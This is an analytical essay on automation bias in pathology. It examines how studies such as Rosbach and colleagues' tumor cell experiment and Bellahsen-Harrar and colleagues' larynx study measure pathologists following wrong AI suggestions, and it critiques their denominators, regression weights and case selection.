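### Scoring errors by their consequences

Counting right and wrong answers gives every error the same weight, although some are much more dangerous. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues think confusing normal tissue with low-grade dysplasia has little clinical impact. But if a pathologist calls an invasive cancer normal, the patient may go untreated, and the team cites evidence that patients diagnosed late don't live as long. Mistaking the same cancer for high-grade dysplasia is less dangerous because that diagnosis still calls for treatment or close follow-up.

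Suppose two pathologists each diagnose ten slides correctly on their own and then see a wrong suggestion on every slide. Pathologist A adopts three of the suggestions, each time changing a diagnosis of normal tissue to low-grade dysplasia. Pathologist B adopts one, changing a diagnosis of invasive cancer to normal tissue. The table shows three ways to score these invented answers. The clinical penalty is 1 point for mistaking normal tissue for low-grade dysplasia and 20 points for calling an invasive cancer normal.

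| Score | Pathologist A | Pathologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of ten | 7 | 9 |
| Total error in steps between classes | 3 | 3 |
| Clinical penalty | 3 | 20 |

B resisted the wrong suggestions better when scored by simple agreement. The two did equally well when scored by the number of steps, because normal tissue and invasive cancer are three classes apart. A did much less harm when scored by clinical consequence. The figure of 20 points is arbitrary, but B has the worse score as long as missing a cancer counts as more than three times as bad as mistaking normal tissue for low-grade dysplasia.

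Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues used a version of kappa that weights errors by the number of steps. This is better than treating all errors alike, but it gives every step equal weight. In prostate cancer, the step from group 1 to group 2 matters more than most. Doctors generally manage group 1 tumors by active surveillance, with regular checks instead of immediate treatment, while higher groups are more likely to lead to surgery or radiation. A pathologist who wrongly moves a tumor from group 1 to group 2 may therefore expose the patient to an unnecessary operation. The step from group 4 to group 5 seldom changes treatment as much.

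For this reason, many studies of prostate grading software reduce the scale to group 1 against groups 2 to 5, as Zhu and colleagues explain. Scoring only the errors that cross this boundary has the same drawback as scoring tumor cell percentages by whether they fall on the correct side of 25%, since a group 2 tumor graded as group 5 counts as correct. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues make a related criticism of a study of stomach biopsies by Ba and colleagues, which combined "malignant" with "possibly malignant" and "benign" with "possibly benign". They argue that this two-way choice doesn't reflect real practice.

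The larynx study describes 15 missed cancers on slides where the model had correctly predicted carcinoma, in 12 cases with high confidence. In all 15, the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia, one step too low. The misses of two or three steps that it describes all occurred when the model was also wrong. One newly certified pathologist and one experienced pathologist without head and neck training accepted predictions of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue for slides that contained cancer.

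Two of the specialists also missed cancers, but their answers were closer to the correct diagnosis. One accepted the model's prediction of high-grade dysplasia. The other rejected a prediction of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade dysplasia. Measured by simple agreement, all four pathologists were equally wrong. Counting only answers that match the wrong suggestion would leave out the second specialist.

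The same problem affects studies that combine several kinds of diagnosis. In the lung trial by Guo and colleagues, pathologists replaced 12 correct diagnoses with the model's wrong ones. Because the trial covered several tasks, that total doesn't show how much the changes would have harmed patients. To judge the harm, researchers would have to list which diagnosis replaced which.

### Lessons for training young pathologists

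Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that young and non-specialized pathologists are the most vulnerable to automation bias. They suggest that people who doubt their own judgment may treat an algorithm they don't understand as an authority. The evidence for their conclusion is weak because it comes mainly from a few readers and a handful of missed cancers. The eight pathologists did not differ significantly in how often they disagreed with the model. The less experienced readers made more serious mistakes on some slides, but the study doesn't show that they generally followed the model more.

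The model's confidence score was low for all six cancers it missed, so a pathologist who rechecked every low-scoring slide would have looked at each of them again. Before the experiment, all the pathologists attended an online tutorial and received a written guide. Some of the less experienced ones still accepted low-confidence predictions that were badly wrong, and the team concludes that a written and spoken explanation isn't enough for such readers. But every participant received the tutorial, so it may still have prevented some errors.

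Across all slides, the model improved the pathologists' agreement with the ground truth mainly when its confidence was high. On high-confidence slides, the average kappa rose from 0.73 without the model to 0.81 with it. On low-confidence slides, it hardly changed, from 0.52 to 0.53. Most pathologists may have given little weight to uncertain predictions, as they should have. Or they may have followed both good and bad ones, so that the gains and losses cancelled out.

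Meyer and colleagues gave their participants an accuracy rate for the software, which is the same for every slide. Pathologists can use it to judge how much to trust the software in general, but not which suggestions to doubt. A confidence score can differ from slide to slide, so it can help them spot wrong suggestions, but only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Pathologists need to learn this difference because a tool that is right 95% of the time can still be little better than a guess on a particular slide.

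Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues recommend teaching the limits of AI early in training. They point to courses in North American radiology that explain how models work and can bias a reader's judgment. France introduced a mandatory AI course in 2023, but at the time of their article it did not specifically cover AI-induced bias or over-reliance.

The larynx study didn't test whether such teaching works. The team could have shown pathologists their mistakes and tested them again, but with so few misread slides, the pathologists might have remembered the right answers without getting better at judging the model. The researchers instead propose following pathologists from the start of training through their first years of certified practice. Such a study would need new slides with wrong suggestions at each stage and a comparison group without the extra teaching, since pathologists improve with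 experience anyway.

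## Counting correct answers overturned by wrong suggestions

Estimating tumor cell percentage avoids much of the dispute over ground truth that complicates grading. Rosbach and colleagues used this task to look for negative consultations, in which a reader abandons a correct initial answer for a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion. They reported an automation bias rate of 7%.

The researchers have published three articles on the experiment, two in 2024 on automation bias and false confirmation and one in 2026 that adds anchoring. All three are based on the same estimates by the same 28 people, so the later articles don't independently confirm the 7%.

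### Twenty patches, read twice

The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one staff member who works with tissue samples but isn't a physician. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. All were unpaid volunteers from the researchers' professional network, and the team verified each person's role. Another three people completed only the first round.

Rosbach and colleagues took the 20 patches from three public datasets, two of breast cancer and one of colorectal cancer, whose cells were already individually labeled. They deliberately included difficult patches, such as those with dead tissue, uneven staining, many inflammatory cells or very few tumor cells. For each patch, participants entered a number from 0 to 100 and then rated their confidence.

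In the first round, the participants worked alone. After a two-week washout period, they estimated the same patches again with the software's percentage on the screen. Half the patches in each round had a ten-second countdown. Each participant began both rounds with the same half of the patches and the same timer setting, so the timer shouldn't explain differences between a participant's two estimates of a patch.

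The articles don't mention the participant's earlier answer when they describe the second-round screen. A participant who "overturned" a correct answer was therefore making a new estimate, perhaps with no memory of the old one. This is different from writing down 30%, seeing the software's estimate of 20% and changing the number.

The suggestions came from a working cell-detection model, and the team planted no errors. They had trained the model on one of the breast cancer datasets, which supplied at most five of the 20 patches. Its detections were highly accurate on about half the patches, but it made many errors on the others, which Rosbach and colleagues attribute to differences between the datasets.

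A model that fails because an image looks unlike its training data may fail on tissue that a pathologist finds easy. Participants therefore probably had more correct answers that wrong suggestions could overturn than in the lung trial by Guo and colleagues, where the model failed mainly on cases that pathologists also got wrong without it.

### The average error fell

Overall, the participants did better with the software. Without the timer, their average distance from the ground truth fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points. With the timer, it fell from 15.29 to 12.23.

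Rosbach and colleagues report that the software had a statistically significant effect, F(1, 108) = 8.32. The F value compares the difference between conditions with the scatter in the data. The 108 is the error degrees of freedom, which reflects how many independent pieces of information went into measuring that scatter.

The 108 error degrees of freedom don't fit the analysis the articles describe. Each of the 28 participants had an average error in each of four conditions, for a total of 112 averages. Treating these as if they came from 112 different people gives 112 − 4 = 108 error degrees of freedom. A standard repeated-measures analysis, which compares each participant with themselves, would have 27 for the effect of the software.

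The conclusion probably holds despite this problem. The published figures for the two unaided conditions imply a correlation of about 0.4 between participants' errors with and without the timer, so some participants were consistently more accurate than others. A repeated-measures analysis removes these stable differences, which usually makes an effect easier to detect. Even without that advantage, an F value of 8.32 with 27 error degrees of freedom would give a p-value of about 0.008.

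Even a correct analysis couldn't show how much of the improvement came from the software, because the aided round always came second, after participants had practiced the task on the same patches.

### How 560 estimates became 7%

The 28 participants each made aided estimates for 20 patches, 560 in total. The researchers scored each estimate only by which side of the 25% threshold it fell on. They applied this rule afterwards, so no participant judged whether a sample was good enough for testing.

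The researchers then found 67 estimates that had crossed the 25% line to the software's side between the first and second rounds. In 29 of these, the participant had been wrong without the software and the suggestion was on the correct side, so they were positive consultations. The other 38 were negative consultations. Dividing 38 by 560 gives 6.8%, which the articles round to 7%.

So among these switches, the software's side was wrong more often than right, even though the average error fell. Both can be true because most improvements don't change whether an estimate counts as correct. If a patch has 65% tumor cells and a participant moves from 90% to 70%, the error shrinks by 20 points, but both estimates count as correct. The balance between helpful and harmful switches also depends on the software. In the lung trial, which used a far more accurate model, helpful switches greatly outnumbered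 harmful ones.

The rule also leaves out most of the inaccurate estimates. Rosbach and colleagues report that 203 of the aided estimates were within 5 points of the ground truth, 172 were off by more than 5 and up to 12 points, and 185 were off by more than 12, the worst by about 79. The software could have worsened many of these errors without moving the estimate across the threshold, though it didn't cause all of them.

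The small number of switches, 67, doesn't establish Rosbach and colleagues' conclusion that pathologists were "largely unwilling" to adopt suggestions that contradicted their own judgment. The 560 cases include some in which the participant's first estimate was already on the software's side of 25%, so there was no contradiction to resolve. If participant and software were on opposite sides in 134 cases, participants switched to the software's side half the time, but if the number was 335, they did so only a fifth of the time. The articles don't indicate which number is closer to the actual count.

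### What the 7% is a percentage of

The same problem affects the 7% figure, because its denominator is all estimates made with software, including those with a correct suggestion. Suppose pathologists make 100 estimates with software, and 40 of the suggestions are wrong. In 30 of those 40 cases, the pathologist was right without the software, and in nine of those 30, the final answer is wrong. The nine overturned answers are 9% of all estimates made with software, 22.5% of those with a wrong suggestion, and 30% of those with a wrong suggestion where the pathologist was right without the software.

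| What the rate describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all aided estimates that were overturned correct answers | 9 of 100 | 9% |
| Share of wrong suggestions that overturned a correct answer | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Misled rate, the share of correct answers lost when the suggestion was wrong | 9 of 30 | 30% |

The 7% is the same kind of rate as the 9% in this example. It measures how often this group, using this software on these patches, had a correct answer overturned. It is a poor measure of how easily a wrong suggestion misleads a pathologist, because it falls whenever the software improves. If the same pathologists used better software, it might give eight wrong suggestions instead of 40. If they were right alone in six of those cases and still lost 30% of their correct answers, about two of the 100 estimates would be overturned. The rate would drop from 9% to about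 2%, although the pathologists would be just as easy to mislead.

The misled rate counts only cases in which the pathologist was initially correct and the software suggested a wrong answer, because those are the cases in which automation bias can do harm. One weakness is that the denominator becomes tiny when the software is very good. In the lung trial, it was 34.

A radiography experiment comes closer to a useful breakdown because it separates correct from incorrect suggestions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The 4.8-point fall is a net figure, in which mistakes that participants corrected despite wrong advice offset some of the correct answers they lost.

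### Limits on the real misled rate

Calculating the misled rate in the tumor cell experiment requires knowing how many patches had a suggestion on the wrong side of 25%, and how often participants working alone were right about those patches. None of the three articles gives these numbers, though the published totals limit the range of possible rates. Both numbers should be calculable from the patch table and participant data that Rosbach and colleagues released with the 2026 article.

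Every participant saw the same suggestion for a given patch, so each patch with a suggestion on the wrong side accounts for 28 aided estimates and at most 28 negative consultations. There were 38 negative consultations, so at least two patches had such suggestions. The table shows the lowest possible misled rate for different numbers of these patches, assuming that every participant was right about them without the suggestion.

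| Patches with a suggestion on the wrong side | Aided estimates of those patches | Lowest possible misled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% |
| 8 | 224 | 17% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% |

Ten is a reasonable maximum because the model's detections were highly accurate on about half the patches, and an accurate suggestion is usually on the correct side. The true number could be higher, since a suggestion of 24% for a patch with 26% tumor cells is accurate but on the wrong side. If the maximum is ten, the misled rate was at least 14%, twice the published figure.

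The misled rate was probably higher, because some participants must have been wrong about these patches without AI help. If there were four such patches and participants were right without help in three-quarters of the estimates, there would be 84 correct answers that wrong suggestions could overturn, and the misled rate would be 45%. In the lung trial it was 35%.

The 38 negative consultations may therefore come from a few images, and the count could have been very different if the team had chosen a few other images. A simple 95% confidence interval for 38 out of 560 runs from about 5% to 9%. The real uncertainty is larger because this calculation treats the estimates as independent, although they share 20 images and 28 readers.

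### Switches that might have happened anyway

In the first article, Rosbach and colleagues write that the software led to errors "that would not have occurred" without it. The 2026 article makes the weaker claim that such errors are "unlikely to occur without system input". The experiment can't establish either claim, because no group estimated the patches a second time without the software.

Near the 25% threshold, ordinary variation between two estimates can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If a participant says 26% in the first round and 24% in the second, and the suggestion was also below 25%, the case counts as a negative consultation even if the suggestion had no influence.

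In an invented example, a patch has 30% tumor cells, the software suggests 20%, and each unaided estimate has a one-in-four chance of falling below 25%. If 28 pathologists estimate the patch twice without ever seeing the suggestion, about five will be right the first time and wrong the second (28 × 3/4 × 1/4). Under the counting rule, all five would count as correct answers overturned by the software. Seven such patches would produce about 37 of these cases, almost the number in the experiment.

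It's unlikely that so many of the 20 patches were that close to the threshold, since the team chose them to cover a broad range. For a patch with 60% tumor cells, hardly anyone's estimate would drop below 25% by chance. But when a patch is near the threshold, even a small error by the software can put its suggestion on the wrong side, so such patches may be overrepresented among the negative consultations.

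The researchers made the problem worse by starting with estimates that were correct in the first round, because these could only stay correct or become wrong. Some were correct by luck, which won't always repeat.

Counting switches from wrong to right, against the software's suggestion, should provide a partial check. On the invented patch, about five pathologists would switch this way. Chance variation alone produces roughly equal numbers of switches in each direction, while an influential wrong suggestion produces more from right to wrong. In the lung trial, when the model was wrong, switches from right to wrong were three times as common as the reverse. The articles on tumor cell percentage give only the switches toward the software. The evidence for 38 overturned answers would be weak if participants also moved away from wrong suggestions 30 times, but fairly strong if they did so five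 times.

This check can't separate the software's influence from practice or declining effort in the second round. To do that, the researchers would have needed a group that repeated the task without the software, or a crossover design like Kiani and colleagues' liver experiment, in which some participants used the assistant first.

The suggestions seem to have caused at least some of the 38 errors. Participants' second estimates generally moved toward the software's numbers, even when these were further from the truth than their own first estimates. The final answers in the 38 cases were also 23.6 percentage points from the ground truth on average, so they can't all have been slips of a point or two around a true value near 25%. But the standard deviation was 19.3 points, so many could still have been small slips. The 38 is best read as an upper limit on the number of correct answers that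 wrong suggestions overturned.

### Comparison with other medical research

Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range in the review by Goddard and colleagues, and take this as a sign that automation bias is robust across clinical settings. They name five studies of negative consultations from that review, none of them in pathology.

The share of all cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct answer depends on the quality of the software, the skill of the doctors and their willingness to follow advice, so doctors who behave differently can have similar rates. Suppose one program is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 50%, and doctors working alone would get 90% of those cases right. If doctors abandon 75% of those correct answers when using the first program and 15% when using the second, the rate is 6.75% for both, even though doctors using the first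 program are five times as likely to be misled by wrong advice.

The denominators also have to match. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes an experiment with a computerized diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice "in 6% of cases". This is the same kind of rate as the 7% only if "cases" means all cases, including those with correct advice, rather than just those with wrong advice. A range of 6% to 11% could mix both kinds of rate, so its agreement with the 7% is weak evidence unless each study used the same denominator.

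The technology also differed. Judging by their titles, two of the five studies tested whether doctors could answer clinical questions using electronic information sources. A doctor who searches for an answer and misreads the results makes a different mistake from a pathologist who accepts a number the software displays beside the image.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera for the finding that faulty decision support makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. This increase is relative to the error rate without the faulty advice, so it doesn't mean that 26% of correct answers were overturned. If doctors are wrong in 20% of cases without advice, a 26% increase raises their error rate to about 25%.

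In the earlier invented example, the pathologists working alone were wrong in ten of the 40 cases with a wrong suggestion. If they stayed wrong in those ten and lost nine correct answers, their errors rose from ten to 19, an increase of 90%. The same nine overturned answers can therefore be reported as 9%, 22.5%, 30% or 90%, depending on the denominator.

Experiments that report accuracy only for wrong suggestions often produce much more alarming numbers. In the mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, accuracy among very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Much of the difference between that 37-point fall and the 7% could come from the denominator, even though the comparison makes pathologists look far more resistant than radiologists.

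### Estimates, not patients

*Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *The Pathologist*, includes a quotation saying that the 7% "represents real patients receiving wrong answers". The start of the quoted sentence closely follows the 2024 abstract by Rosbach and colleagues, but the part about patients isn't in the abstract, and it is wrong. The participants estimated percentages on patches from public datasets, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The 560 estimates weren't 560 cases either, since all 28 participants saw the same 20 patches.

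Casu, chief medical officer of a company that makes pathology software, also writes that pathologists abandoned their answer in seven of every 100 cases where they had initially been right, but the experiment's denominator was all aided estimates. He says that the wrong suggestions caused the changes, which the experiment can't prove without a control group. He also says that participants examined whole-slide images, but they saw patches.

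These mistakes distort the result in opposite directions. The sentence about patients presents an experimental rate as clinical harm, which nobody measured. Readers who take the 7% as the chance that a wrong suggestion overturns a correct answer will probably underestimate that chance, because even the lowest plausible misled rate in the experiment is about twice as high.

An overturned answer does not harm the patient if the laboratory notices the problem and repeats the test in time. A wrong percentage can also do harm without crossing 25%, because other tests have different limits.

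## Measuring shifts toward the suggestion and shared errors

The count of overturned answers leaves out any shift that stays on one side of 25%, even if a pathologist moves from a correct 80% to 45% because the software suggested 40%. These shifts can still matter because, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, a wrong tumor cell percentage can also affect tests for extra or missing copies of a gene and estimates of how much cancer remains after drug treatment. To measure such shifts, they borrowed two formulas from research on advice-taking, in which people make an estimate, receive advice and then revise the estimate.

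### Two formulas for partial influence

The weight of advice is the reader's movement toward the suggestion divided by the distance between the first estimate and the suggestion. If I is the first (initial) estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the formula is:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

A reader scores 0 for ignoring the advice and 1 for adopting it completely. The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and it is unstable when the two are close. If a reader goes from 30% to 35% after a suggestion of 31%, the weight is 5. Researchers often set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

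The reliance score avoids values outside this range by using absolute distances, which ignore direction:

reliance score = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

It is undefined only when all three numbers are identical, and Rosbach and colleagues excluded those cases. The table compares the two measures for a reader who first estimated 30% and then saw a suggestion of 50%.

| Final estimate | What the reader did | Weight of advice | Reliance score |
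|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Moved halfway to the suggestion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | Moved 5 points away from it | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 60% | Went 10 points past it | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The measures agree when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the suggestion. Outside that range, the reliance score can be misleading. The reader who moved away from the suggestion, to 25%, gets the same score as one who moved toward it and stopped at about 33%. The reader who overshot gets the same score as one who stopped at 45%.

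The reliance score counts movement away from the advice as reliance, so ordinary inconsistency raises it. Suppose many readers first estimate 30%, see a suggestion of 50% and ignore it, but by chance half of them say 20% the second time and the other half say 40%. Their average weight of advice is correctly 0, but their average reliance score is 0.375. Setting negative weights of advice to 0 also inflates the average, though less, to 0.25. If the suggestion equals the first estimate, any change produces a reliance score of exactly 0.5.

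### How much weight the suggestion received

The mean reliance score in the tumor cell experiment was 0.51. To get a measure that keeps the direction of movement, Rosbach and colleagues rearranged the weight of advice formula so that the final estimate is a weighted average of the first estimate and the suggestion. If the weight of advice is 0.4, for example, the final estimate is 0.6 times the first estimate plus 0.4 times the suggestion. They then fitted a linear mixed-effects model to all 560 aided estimates to find the two weights that best predicted the final answers. The model accounts for some participants' general tendency to estimate higher than others.

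In the model of participants' final estimates, the participant's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's suggestion had a weight of 0.44. For a first estimate of 60% and a suggestion of 40%, these weights give a final estimate of about 51%, ignoring the model's constant. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring, with participants weighting the software's suggestion nearly as heavily as their own first estimate.

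Both weights were significant (p < 0.001), but the p-value for the suggestion is probably too small. There were only 20 different suggestions, one for each patch, and the model does not account for differences between patches. If a patch appears to contain more tumor than it does, most of the 28 participants will overestimate the amount, so their errors are not independent.

An average weight also doesn't show how individual participants used the suggestions. A weight near one half could mean that everyone moved halfway toward each suggestion, or that participants copied the suggestion on half the patches and ignored it on the rest. Moving halfway carries part of every software error into the participants' estimates, while copying on half the patches carries over some errors in full.

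### Comparison with other experiments on advice

People usually move only about 30% of the way toward advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. They also cite experiments by Logg and colleagues in which people moved an average of about 45% of the way toward advice from algorithms. Because Rosbach and colleagues' own results are well above 30%, they suggest that people may follow advice from algorithms more readily than advice from other people, a tendency known as algorithm appreciation.

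Two experiments with clinicians gave similar results. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), general practitioners saw descriptions of invented patients and advice from a real cancer risk calculator. On average, they gave the calculator and their own judgment equal weight. Rosbach and colleagues quote the weight of advice as about 0.54. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, the average weight of advice was 0.44 when it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when it came from another clinician, a statistically significant difference.

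The match between this 0.44 and the pathologists' 0.44 is less informative than it looks. In the usual advice-taking experiment, people revise an estimate they have just made, so someone who ignores the advice can repeat the number and score 0. The pathologists made a fresh estimate weeks later, so even one who ignored the software could land closer to the suggestion by chance. The mean reliance score of 0.51 is even harder to compare, because the benchmarks use a different measure, the weight of advice.

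A weight of about one half may also not be too high. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, according to which moving halfway toward advice is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their average is the best guess. In the tumor cell experiment, the suggestion was closer to the ground truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. Participants who couldn't tell these cases apart had good reason to give the software about half the weight.

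One difficulty with calling this effect anchoring in the classic sense is that the software's percentage is evidence about the patch. In the experiments that made anchoring famous, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a number unrelated to the question, so any movement toward it was an error. Movement toward the software's percentage is an error only when pathologists give it more weight than it deserves.

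### Why an unseen suggestion would also get a weight

The 0.44 includes both the influence of the suggestion and shifts that would have happened without it. Suppose a patch has 60% tumor cells, a pathologist estimates 80%, and the software suggests 62%. If the first estimate was too high partly by chance, a second, unaided look will probably give a lower number, perhaps 70%. That is closer to 62%, so it looks as if the pathologist followed the software.

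The same happens in the regression model. A second unaided estimate is the true percentage plus a new error, so the best way to predict it is to estimate the true percentage. If the software's suggestion and the pathologist's first estimate are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best prediction is their average. The model would then give the suggestion a weight of about 0.5, even if the pathologist had never seen it.

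Real readers also repeat some of their errors. A pathologist who tends to mistake inflammatory cells for tumor cells will probably do so both times. Repeated errors make the first estimate a better predictor of the second and lower the weight of an unseen suggestion. If a reader's errors on the two occasions were correlated at 0.5, the weight would be about 0.25.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They warn that regression weights are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser have the same information, because their estimates then rise and fall together. This applies here because the pathologist and the software judge the same patch.

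### What low-quality suggestions add

In an appendix to the 2026 article, Rosbach and colleagues partly tested whether the suggestion received a weight only because it tracks the truth. They fitted the model separately to the 297 cases in which the suggestion was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, which they call high-quality advice, and the 234 in which it was further away, which they call low-quality advice. If tracking the truth were the only reason for the weight, it should be much smaller for low-quality advice.

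In participants' final estimates, high-quality suggestions had a weight of 0.74, compared with 0.26 for the first estimate. Low-quality suggestions had a weight of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), compared with 0.64 for the first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants couldn't fully disregard inaccurate suggestions, even when they "likely recognized their diminished reliability".

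The difference between 0.74 and 0.30 isn't good evidence that participants recognized anything. Sorting the cases by whether the first estimate or the suggestion was closer to the truth changes how well each predicts a second look, whether or not anyone sees the suggestion. In the low-quality group, the first estimates are by definition closer to the truth, so they would get most of the weight anyway.

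The table compares the published weights with the weights a suggestion would receive if readers never saw it, in two hypothetical experiments. The calculation assumes that the software and readers are equally accurate, that their errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, and that the patches differ from one another by much more than the typical error.

| Cases | Weight in the real experiment | Never shown, readers' errors don't repeat | Never shown, readers' errors correlate at 0.5 |
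|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Suggestion closer to the truth | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Suggestion further from the truth | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The overall weight and the weight of high-quality suggestions both fall between the two invented results, so they could reflect a little influence or a lot. The weight of low-quality suggestions is higher than in both, so it is the best evidence in the model results that the suggestions pulled the estimates, though the excess is smaller than the full 0.30.

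Even this evidence depends on the software's errors being unrelated to the readers' errors. If inflamed patches cause the software and the readers to overestimate, a suggestion the readers never saw will predict both the truth and the errors in their second estimates, and its weight in the model will rise. For a baseline, researchers could fit the same model to estimates from a control group that never saw the suggestions, then subtract the weight that the suggestions received there.

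The low-quality cases also combine two situations that researchers should separate. Suppose the truth is 30%, the reader's first estimate is 40% and the suggestion is 60%. An unaided second look would usually move the estimate down toward 30%, away from the suggestion, so a final estimate of 50% would be strong evidence that the suggestion influenced the reader. But if the truth is 50%, the first estimate is 40% and the suggestion is 65%, an unaided second look would tend to move the estimate up, toward both the truth and the suggestion.

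In that second example, the low-quality suggestion helps. A reader who moves halfway from 40% to 65% ends at 52.5%, which is 2.5 points from the truth instead of 10. A suggestion can therefore be worse than the reader's own estimate and still improve the final answer, if the two errors are in opposite directions. When both errors are in the same direction, averaging can't cancel them, and false confirmation becomes a concern.

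### When reader and software make the same mistake

Rosbach and colleagues take the idea of false confirmation from a study by Rosenbacke, in which doctors used AI to help assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Hardly any doctors changed a wrong decision when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The proportion was about the same in the melanoma data of Wies and colleagues, but it doesn't show how many errors the AI's agreement caused in either study.

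In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues asked whether participants relied more on a wrong suggestion when it was close to their own wrong estimate. They regard such reliance as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes.

The researchers started with 216 cases in which the first estimate, suggestion and final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was more than five points from the truth. They then compared the distance between the first estimate and the suggestion with the distance between the final estimate and the suggestion. The slope was 0.61, so for every additional ten points between the first estimate and the suggestion, the final estimate was about six points further from the suggestion. They take this as a sign that people follow advice more closely when it agrees with them.

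But a reader with no such preference would produce the same slope. Suppose a reader always moves 39% of the way toward the suggestion. If the suggestion is 10 points away, the final estimate ends up 6.1 points from it, and if it is 40 points away, 24.4 points. The remaining distance is always 61% of the original, so the slope is 0.61. A reader who ignored every suggestion would have the highest slope, 1, even though such a reader can't favor suggestions that agree.

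The model's constant, −0.72, isn't evidence of a preference for agreeable advice either. It means that when the suggestion and the first estimate are identical, the final estimate is close to them, as it would be for anyone who roughly repeats the first estimate. If readers preferred agreeable advice, the line would curve, because they would move most of the way toward close suggestions and only a little toward distant ones.

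The sign of the slope is also inconsistent with the article's definitions of the two quantities as F − A and A − I. With a fixed weight of 0.39, a first estimate of 30% and a suggestion of 50% give a final estimate of 37.8%. F − A is then −12.2 and A − I is 20, so the slope is −0.61, not +0.61. A slope of +0.61 would mean that final estimates typically went well past the suggestion, to 62.2% in this example. That contradicts the weights from the other models, so the researchers probably reversed one of the subtractions in calculating or labeling the variables. The size of the slope is unaffected.

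An analysis in the article's appendix makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for the slope. When Rosbach and colleagues grouped all 560 cases by the accuracy of the final estimate, the slope was 0.52 for estimates within five points of the truth, 0.64 for moderate errors and 0.49 for severe ones. If pathologists gave the suggestion a fixed weight, these slopes would mean they moved 48%, 36% and 51% of the way toward it. The pattern is about as strong when the final estimate is right as when it is badly wrong, so it isn't specific to shared mistakes.

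### Different weights for close and distant suggestions

Rosbach and colleagues recognized that a fixed weight could explain the slope, so they compared the weights directly. They kept cases where both the first and final estimates were more than five points from the truth, then divided these cases by whether the suggestion was within 15 points of the first estimate. For the close suggestions, they also required the suggestion to be more than five points from the truth and all three errors to be in the same direction.

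| | Close suggestion, shared error | Distant suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the first estimate (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Weight of the suggestion (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Mean reliance score | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Participants gave the software more weight than their own first estimates when its suggestions were close to those estimates, but weighted the two almost equally when the suggestions were distant. If everyone gave the software a fixed weight, the numbers in both columns should be similar. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the difference shows confirmation bias.

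The standard errors are too large for such a firm conclusion. The suggestion's weight differs by 0.17 between the groups, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.18 if the groups are treated as independent, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The weights for close suggestions are particularly uncertain because the first estimate and the suggestion are nearly the same number. If a reader says 40%, sees 45% and ends at 43%, giving more weight to one number or the other barely changes the predicted final estimate.

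Pálfi and colleagues also found that the calculator's influence on the general practitioners did not fall substantially when its advice conflicted with their own view. Their experiment involved cancer risk rather than tissue and didn't select for shared errors, but it is a reason not to assume that clinicians generally prefer advice that agrees with them.

### What selecting by the final error does

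The way Rosbach and colleagues chose cases could also create a difference between the groups. They kept only cases with a wrong final estimate, but the final estimate is also what the model is meant to explain. The suggestion had to be wrong in the close group but could be accurate in the distant group. If a participant copied an accurate suggestion, their final estimate would be correct and the case would be excluded.

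In the following invented example, the true value is 30% in both cases. Each of the three readers treats close and distant suggestions the same way. One ignores them, one moves halfway toward them, and one copies them.

| Reader | First estimate 40%, suggestion 50% | First estimate 60%, suggestion 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the suggestion | Ends at 40%, kept | Ends at 60%, kept |
| Moves halfway | Ends at 45%, kept | Ends at 46%, kept |
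| Copies the suggestion | Ends at 50%, kept | Ends at 32%, dropped |
| Average weight of advice in the cases kept | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The close suggestion now seems to have twice the influence of the distant one, although no reader favored it. The good advice worked for the reader who followed it, so that reader is missing from the distant group.

Selection can also make the suggestions in the close group look more influential than they were. Suppose a reader with a first estimate of 40% sees the wrong suggestion of 50%, looks at the tissue again and says 33%. This reader resisted the software, but the analysis drops the case because the final estimate is within five points of the truth. The analysis therefore tends to exclude readers who resisted close, wrong suggestions or accepted distant, accurate ones. Both exclusions bias it toward the published result.

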